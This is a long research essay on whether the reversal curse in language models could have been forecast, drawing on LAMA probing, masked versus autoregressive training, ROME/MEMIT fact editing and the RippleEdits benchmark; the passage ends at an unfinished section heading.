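Before September 2023, there was little other evidence on whether language models could recall a fact in both directions, and it was weak.

The most widely used test of factual knowledge was LAMA, a collection of fill-in-the-blank statements introduced in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019). Each fact has a subject, a relation and an object, and the blank always replaces the object. To test some subjects as well, the team included the inverses of a few relations. For example, the missing word is the country in "Paris is the capital of …" and the city in "The capital of France is …".

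Petroni and colleagues reported one combined score for these two relations, so their results don't show whether the directions differed. BERT-large scored 74.5% and BERT-base 68.0%. Two left-to-right models scored 17.0% and 36.5%, but they had been trained on far less text. *AutoPrompt* (2020), which compared LAMA's prompts with automatically generated ones, reported BERT's scores for each direction. With LAMA's prompts, BERT named the correct country 73.93% of the time and the correct capital 62.16% of the time. For another inverse pair, it scored 23.61% on "is part of" and 11.07% on "consists of".

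These gaps probably come from differences in the facts and answers tested, rather than from a difference between forward and reverse recall. The two capital relations do not cover the same facts. *Factual Probing Is [MASK]* (2021) lists 233 LAMA facts for the first and 702 for the second, so most of the cities that BERT had to name have no matching question about their country. Petroni and colleagues found that BERT did better when the answer was common in its training text, but not when the subject was. Countries are probably mentioned more often than their capitals, which would make them easier to produce. For "consists of", a thing usually has many parts, but the question accepts only some of them.

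Weir, Poliak and Van Durme (2020), in *Probing Neural Language Models for Human Tacit Assumptions*, tested everyday concepts instead of named entities. They gave BERT and RoBERTa sentences such as "A ___ has fur, is big, and has claws" and checked how highly the models ranked "bear". They also did the reverse, asking what a bear has. The models did reasonably well at finding the concept, especially with several clues, and their lists of properties overlapped with those that people give. However, the team scored the two tasks differently, so the results cannot show which direction was easier. Books and websites also mention bears both before and after their properties. An autoregressive model could not take the first test in this form, because the blank comes before all the clues.

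The closest thing to a test of a GPT model was *DLAMA* (June 2023), a version of LAMA with facts from more cultures. Its question templates for GPT-3.5-turbo included one for the capital of a given country and one for the country that has a given capital. So the materials for comparing the two directions in an autoregressive model existed three months before the cutoff. Such a comparison could have supported the weaker-recall claim, but it could not have tested the no-transfer claim, for the same reason as the Jakarta example.

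Of this group of experiments, only the one by Kassner and colleagues controlled the order of the facts in training. How far its results applied to GPT-3 depended on whether a masked model and an autoregressive model learn the same thing from a sentence.

### What BERT practices when it reads a fact

BERT's training can mask any token in a text for the model to predict. Over many passes through the data, "Barack married Michelle" therefore trains BERT to predict each name from the other, while it trains an autoregressive model only to predict "Michelle" from "Barack married".

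| | Prompt | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive training | Barack married ___ | Michelle |
| Masked training | Barack married ___ | Michelle |
| Masked training | ___ married Michelle | Barack |
| Reverse test | Michelle married ___ | Barack |

Kassner and colleagues kept the reversed sentence out of the training data, but masking still trained BERT to predict "Barack" from "Michelle" and "married". The reverse test requires the same prediction, with only the positions of the words changed.

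The same point can be made with probabilities. The probability that A and B occur together can be split in two ways:

p(A, B) = p(A) · p(B | A) = p(B) · p(A | B)

For true probabilities, the two products are always equal. An autoregressive model that reads A first learns only the factors in the first product. It can learn both exactly and still give a useless value for p(A | B), because nothing in its training makes the two products equal. Kitouni and colleagues call this mismatch the factorization curse and treat the reversal curse as one case of it.

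Even before that paper, a forecaster could have worked through a single example like the one above and seen that Kassner's result might not carry over. The training methods of BERT and GPT were public, and Petroni and colleagues had set out the difference in 2019. The example would not have shown that GPT-3 must fail, since GPT-3's shared weights could still have produced some transfer.

### Was it the masking or the examples?

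BERT had two advantages over GPT-3 that could explain its success. It was trained to make both predictions, and 90% of the facts appeared in both orders in its training data. In the celebrity experiment, only a third of the people had facts in both orders. Perhaps GPT-3 would have learned to reverse facts if more of them had appeared in both orders.

Coda-Forno and colleagues tested almost exactly this in April 2026. One of their datasets had 1,000 artificial entities and 20 relations, each with an inverse. The models saw 99% of the facts in both orders and were tested on the 200 facts they had seen in only one. A masked model trained from scratch got 100% of the reversals right, while an autoregressive model trained on the same data stayed near 0%. A forecaster in 2020 would have wanted this experiment, which shows that next-token training does not teach a model to reverse facts even when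 it sees many reversed examples.

The team then trained the masked model as before but never hid the source entity, which comes first in the forward fact and is the answer to the reverse question. Without practice at predicting that entity, the model's accuracy fell from 100% to 0%. The same change lowered BERT-large's accuracy from 60.2% to 0% on a set of comparisons between nonsense words, and from 86.4% to 0% on the invented celebrities from *The Reversal Curse*.

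Hiding the source entity was necessary, but the masked model did not succeed reliably when it was trained only on that prediction. It succeeded reliably only when training hid both entities at different times. Coda-Forno and colleagues do not explain why, but the result means that direct training on the reverse prediction does not fully explain the model's success.

### Long names

Kassner's entities were single symbols, while a name like "Daphne Barrington" takes up several tokens. This can cause trouble for training like BERT's, which hides a fixed share of the tokens. If training usually leaves part of a name visible, the model can predict the rest from that part without learning to connect the name with the description.

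Kitouni and colleagues tested this with artificial pairs in which each item was several tokens long. An autoregressive model correctly answered 100% of new questions in the forward direction and 0% in reverse. A masked model that hid a fixed share of tokens got only 21% right in one direction and 22% in the other. When the team instead chose the share at random for each example, from none of the text to all of it, the masked model scored 100% in both directions.

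In a second task, the facts formed chains of three entities, so a model that treated every relation as symmetric would confuse the first entity with the third. The model with random shares made no such mistakes. Masking therefore does not inevitably cause the over-reversal seen in BERT in 2020.

BERT does not always fail on long names, as its 86.4% on the invented celebrities shows. *Exploring the Reversal Curse and Other Deductive Logical Reasoning* (Wu, Yang and Wang, 2023), which appeared soon after the cutoff, reported that BERT reached about 99% in reverse on the same celebrity data. That result is less convincing because the task was changed to a yes-or-no question. BERT saw a name and a description together and had to judge whether they matched, so it never had to recall either one.

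The false examples are also a problem, because they replaced the 30 original names with 30 new ones that appeared only in false statements. BERT could have scored well by learning which names were on which list, without using the descriptions. The 99% score is therefore not evidence that BERT had linked each name with its description, let alone in both directions.

### From one position to another

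Masking explains how a model learns to predict A from B when A comes first, but not why it can still do so when A comes last. Jeon, Shin and colleagues pointed out this gap in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (February 2026) and tried to fill it. A masked diffusion model writes text by starting with every token hidden and filling in a few at a time. Like BERT, it learns by restoring hidden tokens, but a random share of the text is hidden each time, as in the more successful version that Kitouni and colleagues tried.

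The theory covers a simplified transformer with a single layer. When such a model fills in a blank at position i, a visible token B at position j adds this amount to the score of candidate A:

α(i, j) · Y(A, B)

Y(A, B) is a stored number that measures how strongly B suggests A, regardless of B's position. The factor α(i, j) is the blank's attention to position j, and it depends on both positions. Training the model to fill in "___ is B" with A increases Y(A, B). The model uses the same number to fill in "B is ___", so A's score rises there too, as long as the blank still attends to B.

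Training an autoregressive model on "A is B" increases Y(B, A), the strength with which A suggests B. It does not change Y(A, B), the strength of the reverse link, because B is not yet visible when the model makes its predictions. In the simplest case, with two tokens and all the stored numbers starting at zero, the probability of the correct reverse answer stays exactly at chance however long training lasts. The matrix memories of the 1970s had the same one-way storage, but it was built in by hand, whereas here it follows from how the model learns.

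Jeon and colleagues trained small one-layer models on pairs of tokens in one order only. Depending on the length of the text, the masked model got between 34% and 56% of the reverse questions right, and the autoregressive model got none. They also varied how the masked model represents position. BERT adds a learned position signal to each token, so what it stores about a token depends partly on where the token appeared. With this scheme, reverse accuracy was 12% for 10-token texts and 28% for 20-token texts. With a scheme that affects only attention, it was above 99% for both lengths.

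This suggests that the 90% of reversed facts that Kassner and colleagues put in the training data helped BERT. Masking taught it to predict Barack from Michelle, but only when Michelle came last. The reversed facts may have taught it that such knowledge also applies when the positions change. This is a guess based on very small models, and GPT-3's failure can be explained without it, but it would explain why BERT did so well even though its position scheme transfers poorly.

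The theory may seem to conflict with another finding by Coda-Forno and colleagues, that models that succeed at reversal store the two directions as separate entries. They compared each model's internal activity when it completed a fact forward and in reverse. The two patterns were far apart, and in the masked model they differed about as much as those of unrelated facts. A simple classifier could not identify a distinctive step from a fact to its reverse. In the masked model, it mostly confused that step with the step to another fact about the same source entity. The distances come from only 20 facts, and the classifier could have missed a more complicated link.

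But the two accounts are compatible. The one-layer model can use the knowledge that B suggests A in either position, but the knowledge that A suggests B is stored in a different number, Y(B, A), which masking has to train separately. On both accounts, a masked model learns each direction of a fact separately and never infers one from the other. Kassner's BERT probably did the same. If so, its success in 2020 was not evidence that it could infer the reverse of a fact, which GPT-3 turned out to be unable to do.

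Large models show the same difference between masked and autoregressive training. Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned two masked diffusion models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, on the celebrity parent-child facts from *The Reversal Curse*, stated in one order. On questions in the reverse order, the diffusion models scored between 44% and 54%, while three autoregressive models of 4 to 8 billion parameters scored between 0.5% and 16%. The families are real, so some correct answers could come from pretraining. The diffusion models also did clearly worse in reverse than forward. On a set of Wikipedia facts, LLaDA reversed 81.5% and Dream only 35%. Dream's developers converted it from an autoregressive model, and Jeon and colleagues suggest that its earlier left-to-right training may still affect it.

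## The Eiffel Tower edit that worked in one direction, 2022

BERT's success in 2020 was weak evidence about GPT models, which are trained to make only one of the two predictions. Better evidence came in 2022. *Locating and Editing Factual Knowledge in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) described a way to change a single fact inside a trained model. In its best-known example, the edit changed the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome, and the edited model then described the tower as standing across from the Vatican. But when Jacques Thibodeau asked an edited model to name the famous tower in Rome, it answered as an unedited model would (*But is it really in Rome*, 2022).

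This looks like the reversal curse, almost a year early. But the editing method writes a fact only under the name of its subject, so a one-way result was close to guaranteed. How much a forecaster should have learned from it depends on how closely such an edit resembles ordinary training.

### Feed-forward layers as memories

A transformer represents each token as a vector and passes it through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The attention part brings in information from other tokens, which in GPT models means only the earlier ones. The feed-forward part then processes each token's vector separately, with two matrices:

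k = σ(W₁x)

m = Wk

Here x is the token's vector, and σ is a function that suppresses negative numbers. The result, k, is a long list of activations. The second matrix, W, turns k into m, which the layer adds to the token's vector.

In 2021 Mor Geva and colleagues proposed that this works as a key-value memory, in which the first matrix produces a key from what the model has just read and the second retrieves the value stored under that key. Damai Dai and colleagues used the idea to edit facts in BERT. They looked for the neurons that contributed most to a fact and wrote the new answer's vector into the corresponding rows of the second matrix.

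In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, the final version of their paper, Meng, Bau and colleagues treated all of W as one memory instead of looking at single neurons. They modeled it on the one-way associative matrices of the early 1970s, which retrieve a value from its key but not the key from the value.

On this view, a model that can complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" has stored "Paris" under a key for the Eiffel Tower. A prompt that mentions only Paris produces a different key, which retrieves whatever the model has stored under Paris.

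### Where a GPT model looks up a fact

The team used causal tracing to find out which parts of the model retrieve a fact. They ran GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it correctly completes with "Seattle". They then repeated the run with random noise added to the vectors for "The Space Needle", which usually spoiled the answer. In a third run they kept the noise but restored one internal vector to its original value, and measured how much of the probability of "Seattle" came back.

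Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Most of this effect came from the feed-forward layers. Restoring only their contribution at that token recovered as much as 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

Meng and colleagues concluded that the model retrieves stored information about a subject when it processes the end of the subject's name. Attention in later layers then copies this information to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. When the model processes "Eiffel Tower", it does not yet have the later words that specify the tower's city or its height, so it presumably retrieves several properties at once.

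These prompts named the subject but not the object, so the tracing could not show how a model gets from Seattle to the Space Needle. It did suggest that the lookup depends on reading the subject's name, which a reversed question leaves out.

### Writing in a new fact

The editing method, Rank-One Model Editing or ROME, changes W in one middle layer:

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

The symbols have the following meanings:

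- **W and W′** are the second feed-forward matrix before and after the edit.
- **k\*** is the key for the subject. The team averaged the activations at the last token of "Eiffel Tower" over 50 texts, each with different random words in front of the name.
- **v\*** is the value that the layer should now return for that key. A search finds a vector that makes the model continue "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome", while changing its continuations of "The Eiffel Tower is a" as little as possible.
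- **C** equals KKᵀ, where the columns of K are keys that the layer already uses, sampled from Wikipedia text. Multiplying k\* by C⁻¹ steers the edit away from directions that many keys share. The course notes in Bau Lab's *Factual Association* describe the result as the "unskewed" direction of the key.
- **Λ** equals (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*). It is the difference between the value the layer should return and the one it returns now, scaled so that the edit has exactly the right size.

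Multiplying W′ by k* gives v* exactly. Of all the matrices that do this, W′ changes the existing memories least, measured by squared error.

The formula also determines what happens to every other key. For any key k, the layer's output changes by

W′k − Wk = Λ · (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk

The part after the dot is a single number, so the edit can only change the output for another key by a positive or negative multiple of Λ. Λ always points from the old value to the new one, here from "Paris" to "Rome".

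### Two keys and four words

For example, suppose each key has only two numbers and C is the identity matrix, so C⁻¹k* is just k*. Let the key for the Eiffel Tower be (1, 0) and the key for Rome be (0, 1). The layer outputs scores for four words. Before the edit, the Eiffel Tower key gives "Paris" a score of 1, and the Rome key gives "Colosseum" a score of 1.

The edit should make the Eiffel Tower key give "Rome" a score of 1 instead. The difference between the new and old scores, in the order Paris, Rome, Colosseum, Eiffel Tower, is

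Λ = (0, 1, 0, 0) − (1, 0, 0, 0) = (−1, 1, 0, 0)

Because the two keys are at right angles, k*ᵀk is zero for the Rome key and its scores stay the same. Real keys usually overlap, however. If the Rome key were (0.6, 0.8), k*ᵀk would be 0.6, and 60% of the edit would leak into Rome's scores:

| Key | "Paris" | "Rome" | "Colosseum" | "Eiffel Tower" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower (1, 0), before | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
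| Eiffel Tower (1, 0), after | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Rome (0, 1), before and after | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rome (0.6, 0.8), before | 0.6 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Rome (0.6, 0.8), after | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 |

The leak makes the model more likely to produce "Rome" after reading about Rome, but the score for "Eiffel Tower" stays at zero.

In a real model, v* is a vector that later layers process further, not a list of word scores, so it might slightly affect the prediction of "Eiffel Tower" by chance. But the search for v* rewards only predicting "Rome" and keeping the output for the "is a" prompt stable, so there is no reason to expect the edit to help in the reverse direction.

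Thibodeau saw leaks of this kind. He edited GPT-2 to output that cheese comes from cow's poop instead of cow's milk, then measured the probability of "milk" and "poop" for several cheeses. For "cheese" itself, the log-probability of "milk" fell by 8.13, making it more than 3,000 times less likely. As the formula predicts, "milk" also became less likely for every other cheese he tested, including cheddar, and "poop" generally became slightly more likely.

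### Thibodeau's swapped prompts

Thibodeau did most of his tests on GPT-2 and some on GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. He gave these examples after the Eiffel Tower edit:

| Prompt | What the edited model produced |
|---|---|
| How can I get to the Eiffel Tower? | Directions that go past the Colosseum |
| The famous tower in Rome is called the | Colosseum |
| The famous tower in Paris is called the | Eiffel Tower |

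Thibodeau wrote that he had swapped subject and object in many other facts and that the model always behaved as if unedited. He did not report how many facts he tried, and he showed generated text rather than probabilities for the swapped prompts. "Eiffel Tower" could have become somewhat more likely without replacing "Colosseum", which the model already strongly associated with Rome. Berglund and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing descriptions for which the model had not already learned an answer, and by comparing probabilities. Thibodeau's results are decent evidence that recall is weaker in the reverse direction after an edit, but they do not directly test the claim that nothing transfers.

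The third prompt may be the most informative, because it concerns a fact GPT-2 learned by ordinary training. The edit replaced "Paris" as the tower's location, yet the model could still name the tower when prompted with Paris. If it had relied on one shared record for both directions, overwriting that record should have damaged both. This suggests that training had stored the two directions separately, though a shared record in some other layer could also have survived the edit.

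Even separate storage would not establish the no-transfer claim, because a model could keep two records and still learn to update both whenever it reads one sentence. Kahana's students may also have held two links for each word pair, yet they recalled the pairs equally well in both directions.

Once, the model answered the Paris prompt with "Eiffel Tower. It's in Rome." Thibodeau wondered whether ROME had made the new fact too strong. The key-value account gives a simpler explanation. After the model produces the words "Eiffel Tower", they are part of its input, and their key retrieves "Rome".

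The edits also failed when a prompt used a description instead of a name. Thibodeau changed the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux to English. The model gave English when the prompt contained her name, but still gave French when the prompt described her as the lead actress of "The Earrings of Madame de". After a similar edit changed Jeff Bezos's mother tongue to French, the model gave Spanish for "the founder of Amazon". The answer to these prompts is still the object of the edited fact, so they are not reversed questions. But the model must also identify the person from a description, and an edit under the person's name does not help with that step.

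Thibodeau concluded more broadly that "what we see as one fact may be multiple facts for a transformer." He connected this to the direction in which transformers process text and suggested that bidirectional models, such as BERT, might be different. Later comparisons of masked and autoregressive training showed that he was right about the contrast. He came close to predicting the reversal curse about nine months before the paper. He also gave the main reason for doubt, comparing ROME to brain surgery that might itself cause the inconsistencies.

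### Why the limits came as a surprise

Thibodeau wrote the post because many people were surprised when he told them about ROME's limits. One reader commented that it had significantly changed their mind about the quality of the edits. Thibodeau thought that most of his results might seem obvious in hindsight.

The team's presentation of ROME helps explain the surprise. In the early version of the paper, Meng and colleagues distinguished "knowing" a fact from merely "saying" it, and they wanted a good edit to change related facts to match. After the Eiffel Tower edit, GPT-J gave directions from Berlin to the tower that involved taking a train to Rome. A reader could easily have concluded that the model now consistently represented the tower as being in Rome.

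However, no test in the team's dataset, CounterFact, could have shown that an edit worked in only one direction. Some prompts reworded the edited fact and others asked the model to write about the subject at length, but all of these named the subject. Other prompts named different subjects, such as the Louvre, to check that the model still placed them in Paris. No prompt named the new object and asked for the subject, so ROME could do well on the whole benchmark even if its edits did not work in reverse.

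The surprise is also relevant to how predictable the reversal curse was. These people followed research on the inner workings of language models, yet many of them had not expected even a targeted edit to work in only one direction. They had a public explanation by the end of 2022. Thibodeau thanked Neel Nanda, among others, for feedback or conversations, and Nanda called the reversal curse unsurprising in September 2023. The acknowledgment doesn't show what Nanda believed in 2022, but it makes it more plausible that his later view was not pure hindsight.

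### The editors' own warnings

The people who developed the methods also acknowledged the limit, so a forecaster could have learned of it without finding Thibodeau's post. The final version of the ROME paper, in the NeurIPS 2022 proceedings, calls the edits directional. According to Meng and colleagues, the model stores the association from Seattle's landmark to the Space Needle separately from the reverse association, so changing both takes two edits. This is a claim about how the model stores facts as well as about the method, but it appears in a short paragraph on limitations, without measurements.

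*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) gave the same warning about the group's next method, MEMIT, stating that "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" must be processed separately. Thibodeau had wondered whether MEMIT would behave differently, since it can make thousands of edits at once and spreads each one over several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J). But each layer still stores the new value under the subject's key, so editing more layers does not create a link from Apple to Tim Cook.

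The ROME team also discussed the direction of edits near the end of an interview with Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos explaining machine-learning papers. Thibodeau had raised his findings with them. The interview was public by 6 November 2022, the date of Lifeboat Foundation's repost, *ROME* (2022).

By the end of 2022, anyone who followed work on knowledge editing could have known that edits to GPT models work in one direction only. Once the reversal curse had a name, voyantvoid, a reader of Thibodeau's post, commented online that the two seemed to match. The connection was harder to make beforehand, because Meng's team had described a limit of their tool and had not predicted what would happen when a model learned new facts from text.

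### Is an edit anything like training?

ROME was bound to fail the swap test because it changes what the key for the Eiffel Tower retrieves and protects everything else as far as possible. Testing the edited model with a prompt about Rome therefore mostly confirms that the algebra is right. Training adjusts the weights in every layer without trying to protect other memories, so it could in principle change what the model retrieves for Rome.

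Research from early 2023 adds to this doubt. ROME and MEMIT can change facts in GPT-J by editing layers 4 to 9, yet causal tracing places many facts outside that range, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. An edit can evidently override a fact without changing the layers where the model stored it, so ROME's success is poor evidence about how GPT-J stores facts.

But a forecaster could have checked how different the two kinds of change really are. Suppose a model trains on "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome". When it predicts "Rome", the training step changes the matrix W in a given feed-forward layer by

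ΔW = −η(g₁k₁ᵀ + g₂k₂ᵀ + …)

with one term for each token the model has read so far. Here η is the learning rate, kᵢ is the key at token i, and gᵢ measures how the error in the prediction depends on the layer's output at that token. Each term has the same form as a ROME edit with C set to the identity: a change in output multiplied by a key. And every key in the sum comes from the words "The Eiffel Tower is in". The key for Rome is missing, because the model has not read "Rome" yet.

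Training does change what the model retrieves for Rome's key, but toward whatever follows "Rome" in the text, which here is a full stop. If the keys overlap, the first step also changes Rome's output, again making "Rome" more likely. This fits the bias toward names at the end of sentences that Lampinen and colleagues later saw in Gemini.

This is essentially Marcus's 1998 argument from training independence. Roger Grosse and colleagues made a related argument about a transformer's layers in August 2023. A forecaster in 2022 needed only the standard rule for training neural networks and the key-value account of feed-forward layers.

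But this calculation covers only one matrix. The same training step also changes attention, the matrices that produce the keys, and the vectors that represent words. GPT-2, for example, uses the same vector for a word as input and as output. Making "Rome" a more likely answer changes that vector, which slightly changes how the model processes "Rome" in a later prompt. Perhaps many such small changes could add up to some transfer. The calculation makes that look unlikely, since nothing pushes the changes toward the right tower, but it doesn't rule it out.

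### A proof for ordinary training, 2026

In February 2026, Ma and colleagues published a theorem that answers part of this objection. They studied a model that learns by ordinary gradient descent, with nobody choosing which key to write under, and proved that it still learns only the forward direction.

Their model is a transformer with one layer. It learns a set of at least two pairs, a₁ and b₁, a₂ and b₂, and so on, which could be wives and husbands. Each training example gives an a and the word "husband" and asks for the matching b. The test gives a b and the word "wife" and asks for the matching a. Each name has its own one-hot vector, and the vector for "wife" is the vector for "husband" with its sign reversed. The model gives equal attention to the name and the relation, so the scores for all possible answers are

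½Wz_name + ½Wz_relation

where the two z's are the vectors for the words in the question. This W belongs to the attention part of the layer, since the model has no feed-forward part. The part of W that acts on names has four blocks:

| | Question names an a | Question names a b |
|---|---|---|
| Score for each a | from a to a | from b to a (reverse facts) |
| Score for each b | from a to b (forward facts) | from b to b |

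If W were a single matrix, training would not change the columns that belong to the b's, because no training question contains a b. But W is the product of two matrices that the model trains together, and all names share one of them, so training on the forward facts can also change the reverse block. This is a simple version of the gap in Marcus's argument, which became less conclusive once the outputs shared weights.

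The proof shows that the shared weights do not help. It relies on an earlier result that gradient descent on such a product tends toward the solution with the smallest nuclear norm, which is the sum of the matrix's singular values. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. In a simplified version without relation words, each block is one number, so the top row is (0, g) and the bottom row is (1, 0). The 1 is the forward knowledge that the model has to learn, and g is the reverse knowledge, which doesn't help with any training example. The singular values are 1 and |g|, so their sum is smallest when g is zero.

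In the full theorem, when the model is asked about a *b*, the matching *a* gets exactly the same score as every other *a*. Ma and colleagues describe the reverse block as zero, though the result requires only that its entries not favor the correct pairs. When they trained such a model on ten pairs, training barely changed the rank of the correct reverse answer. GPT-3 had shown the same pattern in the likelihood test on invented names.

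The theorem supports the inference from one-way edits to one-way training, but only for a very simple model. It fixes the word vectors and the attention by hand, describes the state that training approaches in the long run, and assumes the problem has a single best solution. GPT-3, by contrast, has 96 layers and had been trained on a huge amount of other text before it was trained on the invented celebrities.

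The second half of the paper shows that this other text could matter. Ma and colleagues added an "identity bridge" to the training data, made up of statements such as "The name of Alice is Alice", which contain no information about who is married to whom. In the reduced version, the matrix must now also map each name to itself, so its rows become (1, g) and (1, 1). The sum of its singular values falls from about 2.24 when g is 0 to its minimum of 2 when g is 1. The matrix with the smallest sum therefore contains the reverse knowledge, and Ma and colleagues proved that the full one-layer model then reverses every pair.

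Reversal was harder to achieve in pretrained models. When the team fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on 100 invented couples, the plain identity statements had no effect on reversal. Reaching the 50% success rate required a reworded version, "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", and six copies of each forward fact. Even then, the model first learned a shortcut, answering that the wife of Bob is Bob. Accuracy also fell as names got longer, from almost 100% when the "names" were single-token numbers to about 10% for names of three tokens.

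This is a reason for a forecaster in 2022 to separate the no-transfer claim from the robustness claim. The form of the training update was a good reason to expect little or no transfer from forward statements alone. It was a much weaker reason to expect that no other training data would produce transfer, because in the simple model a few statements with no information about the reverse facts were enough to produce it.

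## Tests of whether edited facts reach their logical consequences, 2023

Thibodeau had relied on examples, but in 2023 several teams tested knowledge editing on a much larger scale and reported scores. They tested whether a model edited to include one new fact also changes its answers about the facts that follow from it. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) called these further changes ripple effects in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. For instance, after an edit that makes Jack Depp the son of Johnny Depp, the model should also identify Jack as a sibling of Lily-Rose Depp.

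Tests published before September 2023 showed that editing a fact in a language model often fails to update the facts that follow from it. But the main benchmarks from that period did not measure reversal separately from other kinds of inference. One paper that did is usually dated to May 2023, though its reversal test first appeared in October.

### Six questions about one edit

Cohen and colleagues released their benchmark, RippleEdits, in July 2023, two months before the cutoff. One of its edits gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The benchmark then tests the edited model on six criteria:

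| Criterion | What the edited model should answer |
|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Nicholas Carminowe's sibling is Prince |
| Compositionality I | The profession of Prince's sibling is Carminowe's profession |
| Compositionality II | The sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records is Carminowe |
| Subject aliasing | The sibling of Prince Roger Nelson is Carminowe |
| Forgetfulness | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling |
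| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is still the same person |

The example for logical generalization is a reversal. The edit makes Carminowe Prince's sibling, and the test question is who Carminowe's sibling is. The answer should be Prince, because "sibling of" is a symmetric relation. The compositionality questions use the edited fact only in its original direction, going either from Prince to Carminowe to a profession or from the record company to Prince to Carminowe.

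The team collected facts from Wikidata, a public database that stores facts as triples. They took 2,000 facts that had recently entered the database, 1,000 random ones, and 1,000 about the subjects of heavily viewed Wikipedia pages. They used the recent facts unchanged as edits, since the older models had presumably never seen them. For the random and popular facts, they made false edits by replacing the object with another of the same type, such as one city with another. They wrote question templates and logical rules by hand for 54 relations, and a program used these to generate the tests.

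### Which edits and questions counted

A model can fail a ripple question because the edit itself did not work, or because the model never knew the other facts that the question depends on. Neither failure is evidence about whether edits spread, so the team tried to filter out both. They kept an edit only if the model gave the new answer when asked about the edited fact directly, and a question only if the model already knew the other facts it required. For example, before asking about someone's new siblings after a change of mother, they checked that the model could name the new mother's children.

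For GPT-2 XL, these filters left an average of 853 of the 2,000 recent edits and 29% of the test questions. They left a larger share of the popular edits, 722 of 1,000, and 71% of the questions. The team filtered separately for each model and method, so the scores come from somewhat different sets of questions, and small differences between them mean little.

The scoring was generous, since the model could write up to 20 tokens and its answer counted as correct if any accepted name for the right entity appeared in them. But the model had to produce that name unaided, as GPT-3 did in the celebrity experiment.

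### Logical generalization scores

On GPT-2 XL, averaged over the three groups of facts, logical generalization was 26.5% for ROME, 29.0% for MEMIT and 39.1% for MEND. MEND is an editing method that trains a second network to convert an ordinary fine-tuning update into a more precise edit. The averages hide large differences between the groups:

| Model and method | Recent facts | Random facts | Popular facts |
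|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 20.2% | 53.6% | 5.7% |
| GPT-J, ROME | 15.2% | 53.8% | 5.5% |
| LLaMA 7B, ROME | 16.7% | 54.3% | 22.0% |
| LLaMA 7B, edit stated in the prompt | 59.6% | 71.1% | 57.2% |
| GPT-3, edit stated in the prompt | 33.3% | 69.0% | 31.0% |

All of these figures were in the July version, so a forecaster could have used them. The last two rows show results with the weights unchanged and a prompt that began by asking the model to imagine that the new fact was true. On LLaMA, this prompting method outperformed ROME in every group.

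The criterion covers much more than reversal, so the table is not a clear early measurement of the reversal curse, even though the 5.5% for popular facts is close to the near-zero scores on invented celebrities. After an edit to someone's mother, the criterion includes questions about the person's siblings, aunts and uncles. To find the siblings, the model has to go from the person to the new mother and from her to her other children, which takes two forward steps and no reversal. These abilities can differ widely in the same model, as Kassner's BERT reversed facts easily but almost never combined two. A low score on a mixture of the two could therefore come from difficulty with either reversing facts or combining them.

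Reversals may even have been rare among the test questions. Cohen and colleagues define logical generalization to include facts about the new object, so the example about Carminowe qualifies. But their description of how the program generated the questions mentions only questions about the edited subject. If the program followed that description exactly, it generated questions about Prince's relatives but none about Carminowe's.

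GPT-3's scores also suggest that many of these questions were hard for some reason other than the direction of the fact. With the edit in the prompt, GPT-3 got only about a third of the questions right for recent and popular facts, whereas a GPT-3 model reversed invented facts almost perfectly when they were in its prompt. The wording of the prompt may explain some of the difference, since the much smaller LLaMA did better with the same wording.

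ROME's results on GPT-J are also hard to explain as reversals. ROME stores the new fact under the subject's name, so a reversed question should fail whether or not the subject is famous. The score of 53.8% on random facts must therefore come mostly from other kinds of question, or from answers the model could have given without the edit. Cohen and colleagues suggest that related facts are harder to update for popular entities. The groups also contain different relations, which could explain part of the gap.

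The paper's logical generalization scores barely changed between GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, a model four times as large. ROME's average over all the criteria did rise with model size, from a GPT-2 with 345 million parameters to GPT-NeoX with 20 billion, which could have misled a forecaster into doubting the robustness claim. But that average also includes criteria other than logical generalization, such as subject aliasing.

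RippleEdits therefore gave a forecaster some reason to expect that a model edited to hold a new fact would not also learn everything that fact implies. Reversals are one kind of implication, so RippleEdits slightly supports the weaker-recall claim, but it provides almost no separate evidence for the no-transfer claim.

### Earlier tests of entailed facts

In 2021 Peter Hase and colleagues had already tested whether changing a model's judgment of one statement also changes its judgment of statements that follow from it. In May 2023 Zexuan Zhong and colleagues released MQuAKE, a set of questions that take several steps to answer. For example, if an edit changes the model's answer to who the British prime minister is, its answer to who is married to the prime minister should change too. Edited models usually recalled the new fact but did very badly on these questions.

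Also in May 2023, Yasumasa Onoe and colleagues gave models short definitions of things too new to have appeared in their pretraining data, then tested whether the models could draw inferences about them. Putting a definition in the prompt helped more than fine-tuning on it, which helped little. This study is closer to the celebrity experiment than most editing research is, because it includes ordinary fine-tuning on text. But the test sentences named the new thing, just as the definitions did, so the model never had to recall a name from its description.

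In all of this work, models had difficulty using one fact to reach another. A forecaster could have concluded that models store new facts in isolation, and could easily have gone on to expect that learning "A is B" would not enable a model to produce "B is A". That inference was not certain, because reversing a fact requires no second fact, and someone could reasonably have thought that this made reversal the easiest consequence to reach.

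### A reversal test with a misleading date

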